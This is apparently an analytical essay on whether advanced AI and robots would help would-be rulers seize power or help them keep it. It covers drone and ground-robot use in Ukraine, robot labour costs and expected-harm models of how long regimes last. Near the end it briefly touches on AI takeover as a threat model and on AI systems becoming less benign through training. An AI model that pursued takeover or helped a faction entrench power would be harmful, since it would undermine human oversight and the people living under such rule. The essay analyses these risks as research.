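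This evidence is indirect, however, because persuading strangers is only one part of strategy. Better general reasoning could also improve political planning without any special training. Some seizures would need little strategy. Davidson pointed out that a head of state whose military robots were all personally loyal would not need brilliant advice on how to use them.

### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

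The war in Ukraine has shown how fast an army can adopt drones when it has to. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones made 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by its drones between January and late October (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). A government at war has reasons to publish a high count, but drones have plainly become central to the fighting.

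Ground robots are spreading even faster. Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). At that pace, the number doubles about every four and a half months. The vast majority were simple supply runs, which had become too dangerous for ordinary vehicles.

Armed robots have had less success. Russian sources reported in November that Ukraine had attacked positions near Lyman with 28 of them and that Russian forces had repelled the attack. According to Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 20 carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and eight carried explosives to detonate on arrival. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, attributes the defeat to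 Russian drones but notes that Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. Robots used in a coup might likewise face robots on the defending side.

People still operate most of these machines, and a drone pilot can refuse an illegal order just as a tank crew can. AI helps drones navigate, recognise targets and correct their routes when the enemy jams their signals, but UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* reported in September that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

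A ruler or plotter could benefit from AI before it replaces operators completely. If one pilot could direct ten drones, 100 pilots could do the work of 1,000. Recruiting 100 loyal people is much easier than recruiting 1,000, and they may find it easier to fire on a crowd they see only on a screen. But a government also needs forces that can search houses, guard prisoners and hold buildings, and Ukraine's use of robots for supply runs and strikes is weak evidence that robots could soon do these jobs.

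### What an hour of robot labour costs

General-purpose robots could replace strikers, guards and the technicians who keep data centres running. Forethought's 2025 report on coups, citing Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), put the robots' cost at $18 an hour and suggested that mass production could bring it below $1. At the time, a humanoid robot cost about $100,000, manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 a year, and the robots were barely as dexterous as a toddler.

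Todd assumed that manufacturing costs would fall by about 20% each time production doubled, as they have for solar energy. If the hourly cost fell at the same rate, dropping from $18 to $1 would take about 13 doublings, or output of roughly 80 million robots a year. If it fell by 40% per doubling, the fastest rate Todd mentions for any industry, output of about 500,000 robots a year would be enough. Longer-lasting machines could bring the cost down sooner.

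Newer figures are somewhat lower but depend on optimistic assumptions. Huxiu's *人形机器人公布价格与工时，但经济账尚未落定* (2026) examined a September filing by the American company Agility Robotics. Its Digit robot costs about $200,000, or $400,000 over five years with installation, software and maintenance. Agility assumes the robot will work about 31,000 hours in that time, or 120 hours a week, which puts the cost at roughly $13 an hour. At 60 hours a week, it would be nearly $26 an hour, not far below the $30.50 that Agility assumes for a human worker.

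A robot may also produce less per hour than a human worker. One Chinese company's robot handled about 100 packages an hour when it started at a logistics centre, and needed six months of adjustment to reach a skilled worker's 1,200. According to Huxiu, no real project has yet published its costs, useful hours, human interventions and savings together.

Other cost estimates vary mainly because they count different things. Jornal 24 Horas' *Robôs industriais podem custar de US$ 2 a US$ 40 por hora* (2026) gives estimates of $2 an hour from the consultancy Roland Berger, excluding the purchase price, and $10 to $12 from the bank JPMorgan. It also gives a figure of more than $35 for some early industrial use. In *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, Black (2026) thought humanoid robots still had to become cheaper and more dexterous before they could be an important technology.

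They are also still little used. Agility's robots had worked about 65,000 hours in total by June, roughly what 33 full-time employees work in a year. In many countries where coups are common, a soldier costs far less than $13 an hour. A ruler there might pay extra for robot guards that never plotted, but replacing a whole army with them would be expensive.

### AI that can look after itself

A ruler who wants to do without engineers needs AI that can repair and improve itself. The software side is well advanced, since AI already writes much of its developers' code and does some of their research. The physical side depends on robots, which still struggle with dexterity, and on a supply of chips.

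Partial progress could still strengthen a ruler. If AI did the programming and people only replaced broken parts, the ruler would depend on technicians whose work is easier to check than an engineer's. Many more people could also do the job, so selectorate theory implies that each technician would have less bargaining power. The ruler would still need a way to know that the software would follow the ruler's orders.

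Self-improving AI could also change the order in which other capabilities arrive. Forethought argues that once AI can do the research on its own software and hardware, progress may speed up so much that the other abilities needed for a coup appear at about the same time. Research that depends on factories or on observing people would probably speed up less.

### Forecasts of full automation

Forecasts differ by decades. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, they gave a date of 2116.

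The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on wording. AI has also improved a lot since 2023, particularly at computer-based work, so the same researchers might now give earlier dates.

Forecasts for armies also differ. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*). McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, considers a battlefield with hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones plausible within the next few years. Steckler expected replacing existing military equipment to take much longer.

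These forecasts can all be right. Thousands of autonomous drones could fight in Ukraine before 2030, and most armies could still rely on human crews in 2040. For a coup plotter, the important date is when their own country's army has enough of these machines to hold the capital.

### How long a new ruler would have to wait

If AI helps a plotter seize a state before machines can replace soldiers and officials, the new ruler must keep human supporters loyal until those machines arrive. If that took ten years and AI did nothing else to protect such rulers, about one in five would still be in power when the machines arrived, judging by the rulers installed by coups in Zhu's data.

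A shorter wait would change this considerably. The number of coup-installed rulers still in power fell by about 17% a year over their first five years, so roughly 83% would last through a one-year wait. If AI had raised the chance of a successful seizure to 20%, as in the earlier invented example, a plotter would have about a 17% chance of seizing power and still holding it when the machines arrived a year later, compared with about 4% after a ten-year wait. Both figures ignore rulers who fall in their first six months.

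If self-improving AI brought all these abilities at nearly the same time, almost anyone who seized power with AI could immediately use it to replace the people who might remove them.

### Which orders support the claim

The entrenchment claim is that AI cuts the risk of losing power by a larger factor than it raises a plotter's chance of success. The claim is strongest if governments get surveillance, office automation and reliable armed machines before outsiders gain any advantage. If these tools cut an autocrat's risk of losing power from 10% to 4% and an outside plotter's chance of success from 5% to 3%, for example, AI would make power easier to keep and harder to seize.

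The same order could count against the claim in a democracy, where a president could use these tools to finish an executive coup.

The claim is weakest if a small group gets sole use of superior cyber and planning abilities years before machines can replace enforcers. If the chance of a successful seizure rose from 5% to 20% while the hazard of losing power fell only from 10% to 8%, the seizure factor would be 4 and the keeping factor 1.25. There would be more coups, but most new rulers would still fall within a few years.

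If reliable armed machines came first, the answer would depend on the country. Suppose they cut the ruler's hazard of losing power only from 10% to 4%, a factor of 2.5, because human engineers could still betray the ruler. In a country where coups already succeed half the time, raising the success rate to 80% is a factor of only 1.6, which supports the claim that AI changes keeping power more than seizing it. In the earlier example of an established democracy, the chance of seizing power rose by a factor of 100, which would refute the claim.

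Existing autocracies already use AI surveillance, which gives some support to the claim that AI changes the keeping of power more than the seizing of it, although the measured effects of surveillance are modest. General-purpose robots and AI that maintains itself would protect a ruler most, but they seem likely to come last. AI could therefore help more with seizing power while armies have some loyal machines but still need engineers, and more with keeping power once rulers no longer need those engineers.

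## Expected harm when a regime could last far longer

Which AI abilities arrive first affects how many seizures succeed and how long the new rulers last. These two effects do not contribute equally to the harm AI could do. A simple model shows why:

expected harm = chance of a successful seizure × harm per year × expected years in power.

If the yearly hazard of losing power is constant, the expected number of years in power is one divided by the hazard. A dictator facing a 10% hazard would therefore last 10 years on average. If each year of dictatorship does one unit of harm, a plot to install that dictator with a 5% chance of success has an expected harm of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 units.

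Doubling the chance of success or halving the hazard doubles the expected harm. But the chance can't exceed 100%, so better odds alone could raise this plotter's expected harm to 10 at most. Time in power has no such limit. A hazard of 0.1% would raise the expected harm to 50, and a hazard of 0.01% would raise it to 500. This favours the entrenchment claim, though less so for an established democracy, where the chance of success starts near zero. It doesn't show that AI will lengthen reigns, only that there is more room for it to do so.

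Because the quantities multiply, some of the added harm can't be attributed to either one alone. In the first example, raising the chance of success from 5% to 20% adds 1.5 units, and cutting the hazard from 10% to 1% adds 4.5. Doing both adds 19.5, so 13.5 of those units arise only because AI helps with both seizing power and keeping it.

### Removing causes of downfall one at a time

Suppose a ruler has a 10% yearly risk of forced removal, split among causes in the proportions Svolik found. The table shows the effect of eliminating these causes one after another.

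| Dangers removed | Yearly hazard | Expected years in power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 |
| Insiders | 3.2% | 31 |
| Insiders and the public | 1.2% | 84 |
| All except foreign intervention | 0.5% | 190 |

As before, how much each step adds depends on the order in which the dangers are removed. Preventing assassinations adds more than 100 years in the last row, but would add only about eight months for a ruler who still faced all the other dangers.

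The table also leaves out old age. For a ruler with 30 years left to live, the expected reign would be about 19 years if insiders posed no danger, and about 28 if foreign intervention were the only remaining threat. The much longer times in the table apply to a ruler who does not age, or to a regime that survives its rulers' deaths.

### When the causes are connected

The calculation treats the causes as separate, but the same anger can bring down a ruler in several ways. If Acheampong's officers had been unable to remove him, the strikes might eventually have done so. If half of the rulers whom insiders removed would otherwise have lost power for another reason at about the same time, protection from insiders would cut the hazard only to 6.6%, and the expected time in power would be 15 years instead of 31.

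The connection can also work in the ruler's favour. Many revolts succeed only because soldiers refuse to stop them. If that were true of three quarters of the falls caused by the public, soldiers who always obeyed would prevent those falls as well as coups, and the ruler's expected time in power would be about 59 years.

Machines could also create new dangers for the ruler. If there were a 1% chance each year that a shared flaw would disable all the ruler's machines, the 190 years in the last row would fall to about 65.

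### When one dictator replaces another

A dictator's fall ends the harm only if something better follows. According to Lawfare, a fifth of autocrats' exits between 1950 and 2012 led to democracy. Insiders have less reason than protesters to want a change of system, so suppose that democracy follows 10% of removals by insiders and 40% of other forced removals. These invented figures give roughly a fifth overall.

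With a 10% hazard for each ruler, the yearly chance that dictatorship gives way to democracy is then about 2%, and dictatorship lasts 51 years on average. If AI prevented every removal by insiders, dictatorship would last about 77 years. The ruler's expected time in power would triple, but the population's expected time under dictatorship would rise by only about half. Protecting the ruler against the public would be worse for the population than the first table suggests, because removal by the public is more likely than removal by insiders to bring down the whole system.

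### How one unlikely case can dominate the average

Nobody knows what hazard a ruler with advanced AI would face. Suppose there is a 90% chance that such regimes last 10 years on average and a 10% chance that they last 10,000. The expected duration is

(0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × 10,000) = 1,009 years.

The unlikely case supplies 99% of this figure. Because regimes with a low hazard last longer, averaging the two hazards before calculating the duration gives the wrong answer. The average hazard is about 9%, which would imply a duration of 11 years.

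The result depends almost entirely on the chance of the long-lasting case and how long such a regime would endure, and nobody can measure either. If the chance were 1%, the expected duration would be about 110 years. If the chance stayed at 10% but the long-lasting regimes endured for a million years, the expected duration would be about 100,000 years.

Observers would learn only slowly whether a regime was the long-lasting kind. If it survived for 20 years, the chance that it was would rise from 10% to about 48%, but by then it might be much harder to remove.

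The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that an expected value can be infinite even if the future is certain to end. Suppose a regime's chance of lasting more than *t* years is 10 ÷ *t*, for any *t* above 10. Half of such regimes would fall within 20 years, and only one in 1,000 would last more than 10,000 years. But their average duration grows without limit as we count more distant years. It is 56 years if we count only the first thousand years, and 125 if we count the first million.

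### Whether each year would be equally bad

The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population. No regime could keep killing at that rate for long. Suppose a regime does 100 units of harm a year for four years and one unit a year after that. Ruling for another century would make its reign 26 times as long but increase the total harm by only a quarter.

Harm per year might also depend on how secure the ruler is. 80,000 Hours notes that autocrats repress people partly to protect their own power, so a ruler certain to stay in power would have less reason to censor critics or torture dissidents. AI could also produce so much wealth that most people lived better than today's richest, if the ruler allowed it. If the 10,000-year regime did a tenth as much harm per year as the 10-year one, expected harm would fall from 1,009 units to 109.

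80,000 Hours does not find these arguments very persuasive. People willing to seize power may be unusually cruel or selfish, and secure rulers would face no consequences if they stopped caring about everyone else. Even a kind ruler might make a bad moral view permanent. People in Roman or Victorian times would have enforced some terrible mistakes if they could have made their values permanent.

Other researchers fear that the most durable regimes could be the worst. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme case in which AI and robots do all the work and the elite sees no reason for the masses to exist. David Althaus, who studies long-term danger from malevolent and fanatical rulers, argues that fanatics may consider it good to make unbelievers suffer. Their ideologies also forbid doubt, so they might use AI to stop their own beliefs from changing. If the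 10,000-year regime did three times as much harm per year as the other, expected harm would be 3,009 units.

These examples suggest that multiplying average harm per year by average duration can give the wrong expected total. The product is too low if the cruellest rulers last longest, and too high if rulers become milder once they are secure.

### Discounting the distant future

Economists often give future benefits and costs less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, harm a century from now gets about a twentieth of the weight of the same harm today. If the hazard is constant, the discounted duration is one divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate.

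| Discount rate | 10-year regime | 10,000-year regime | Average, with a 10% chance of the longer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10,000 | 1,009 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 909 | 100 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 99 | 18 |
| 3% | 7.7 | 33 | 10 |

At a 3% discount rate, even a regime that never ended would count for only 33 years. Cutting the hazard from 10% to zero would multiply expected harm by at most 4.3, while raising the chance that a seizure succeeds from 5% to 100% would multiply it by 20. Someone who discounts this heavily has more reason to worry about seizure than about entrenchment.

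Ord argues that most reasons for discounting do not apply here. A dollar is worth less to people in the future if they are richer, but this does not make their suffering matter less. People may prefer their own rewards sooner, but experiments suggest they are roughly indifferent to when somebody else receives a benefit. Ord accepts that humanity might not survive to experience a distant harm, but would count that risk directly. If humanity had a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from causes unrelated to the regime, the expected duration would be 100 years, the same as with a 0.1% discount rate.

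The case for treating people equally whenever they live seems strong. But without discounting future harm, the 10% chance of a 10,000-year regime determines the answer, and that figure is still a guess.

### Whether the effects would last

Some people doubt that human actions can affect the distant future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, calls one version of this view "persistence skepticism". In this version, the effects of anything short of the extinction of civilisation eventually disappear, including those of world wars and global dictatorships.

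A mild version of the view has the same effect on the numbers as discounting. If unforeseen changes had a 1% chance each year of ending any regime, however well AI protected it, the 10,000-year regime would last only about 99 years on average, and the overall expected duration would be 18 years.

*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view because a dictator could become entrenched in stages. Ten years in power might lead to another 20, and then to indefinite rule if artificial general intelligence arrived during those 20.

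Suppose the dictator has a 10% chance of losing power each year for the first ten years and a 5% chance each year for the next 20. The chance of surviving all 30 years is about 12.5%. If surviving that long brought 10,000 more years in power, it would add about 1,250 years to the regime's expected duration. Cutting the early risk from 10% to 5% a year would raise the chance of surviving to about 21% and add more than 800 years to the expected duration. Even modest help with keeping power, such as today's surveillance tools, could greatly increase how long the regime is expected to last if much stronger tools arrive in time.

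A regime's harm can continue after the regime ends, and ignoring this is the opposite error. In the simple model, a ten-year dictatorship does 10 units of harm. If it also left its country worse off by 0.01 units a year for the next 10,000 years, that would add another 100 units.

### How researchers weigh permanence

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. In such a dystopia, civilisation survives but is locked into a terrible form with little or no value. It could be a regime that a few people force on everyone else, though Ord also includes dystopias that most people want and ones that nobody wants.

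Ord's later framework implies that a seizure of power is vastly worse if society never recovers than if it recovers late. The total harm from a permanent loss is its yearly size multiplied by the length of humanity's future. If a dictatorship instead postponed all progress by ten years, and humanity's future had a fixed end date, the harm would be roughly ten years multiplied by the difference between how good the world is now and how good it would be at the end. That harm does not grow with the length of the future.

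On AXRP, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, after a takeover by AI itself. Because few people work on preventing coups, he thought additional work on them would be more valuable than additional work on AI takeover. He ranked coups above terrorism with AI-designed biological weapons, partly because he found it easier to see how the effects of a coup could last. He reasoned that many people want power and would try to keep it if they seized it, whereas few people want to kill everyone and almost everyone else would help stop them. Davidson said he had not thought about this comparison in depth.

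A takeover by people could even be worse than a takeover by AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because current models are more patient, honest and selfless than people. But it acknowledges that future training could make AI less nice.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia to be as bad as extinction, or worse, but unlikely. Its rough estimate for the next century multiplies three guesses:

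- a 25% chance that technology makes such entrenchment possible,
- a 25% chance that someone then tries it,
- a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds.

The result is about 0.3%. 80,000 Hours gives this danger a lower priority than its most pressing problems, mainly because it seems so unlikely. Those problems include extreme power concentration, a broader danger that does not require a totalitarian regime or one that lasts for millennia.

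Althaus quoted a much lower figure from the profile, about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours has said it updated the profile after feedback and could easily change its views again. For a 10,000-year regime, a 0.3% chance gives an expected duration of 30 years, while a 1 in 30,000 chance gives four months.

Althaus thought even a chance above 1% was plausible for a less complete outcome, in which a totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a substantial part of the future and causes enormous suffering. 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist a regime that tries to make its tyranny permanent. Althaus doubts this because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s.

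Caplan's estimates also depend heavily on whether rival countries remain. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This falls to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country is left. The expected duration of such a government is therefore at least 50 years overall, one year if the number of countries does not decrease, and 250 years if only one is left.

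### Objections to reasoning from tiny chances

Suppose a government can either prevent a dictatorship that would certainly last 100 years or remove a one-in-a-million chance of one that would last a billion years. The second option prevents ten times as many expected years of dictatorship. But many people would find it absurd to allow the 100-year dictatorship in order to remove such a small chance of the longer one. Philosophers call this the problem of "fanaticism".

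One way to avoid it is to limit how much any outcome can matter. If no regime could count as worse than 1,000 years of dictatorship, the average of 1,009 years would fall to about 109. *Beyond Existential Risk* finds such a limit more plausible for good outcomes than for bad ones. A wonderful society ten times as large may not seem ten times as good, but ten times as many people in torment seems about ten times as bad.

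A less drastic response is to distrust the tiny probabilities. A guess of one in a million could easily be a thousand times too high, which would make the estimate of expected harm too high by the same factor. This objection is weaker against a 10% chance, or even 80,000 Hours' 0.3%, and people routinely insure against disasters less likely than that.

The possibility that a regime could be permanent can also count against concentrating power for the sake of safety. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which a strong world government would remove a 1% chance of extinction from biological weapons, but its authoritarian control would make the rest of the future 5% less valuable. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government has a value of 100, refusing the government gives an expected value of 99, while accepting it gives 95.

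### Where the harm occurs and what AI changes

Nearly all the harm in the model occurs while the ruler holds power, but this does not show that AI changes the keeping of power more than the seizing of it. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives Davidson's estimate of a roughly 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years, compared with perhaps a 2% chance of a coup without AI, which is a fivefold increase. If AI also doubled the time a new ruler lasted, from 10 years to 20, expected harm would rise tenfold, from 0.2 to 2 units. All of that harm would occur after the seizure, but AI would have increased the chance of seizure more than the length of rule.

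AI would have to cut the hazard from 10% to 2% to change the keeping of power by the same factor. In the first table, removing only the danger from insiders would not be enough, but removing the danger from both insiders and the public would.

A ruler can't entrench power that nobody has seized, but many autocrats already have it. Suppose there are 50 democracies, each with Davidson's chances of a coup, and 50 autocracies. Suppose also that AI raises the expected time in power from 10 years to 100 for new and existing rulers alike. Expected harm in the democracies rises by

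50 × (0.10 × 100 − 0.02 × 10) = 490 units.

In the autocracies, expected harm rises by 50 × (100 − 10) = 4,500 units. About nine tenths of the added harm comes from rulers who did not need AI to take power. That share would be smaller if the rulers who would otherwise have replaced them would have been just as bad.

Preventing a seizure becomes more valuable the longer the regime could last. Lowering a plotter's chance of success by one percentage point prevents an average of about five weeks of dictatorship if the regime would be expected to last 10 years, and about ten years if it would be expected to last 1,009 years. Preventing new seizures would not help people who already live under an autocrat. For them, the harm depends on whether AI lowers the present ruler's risk of losing power, and on who would take over if that ruler fell.
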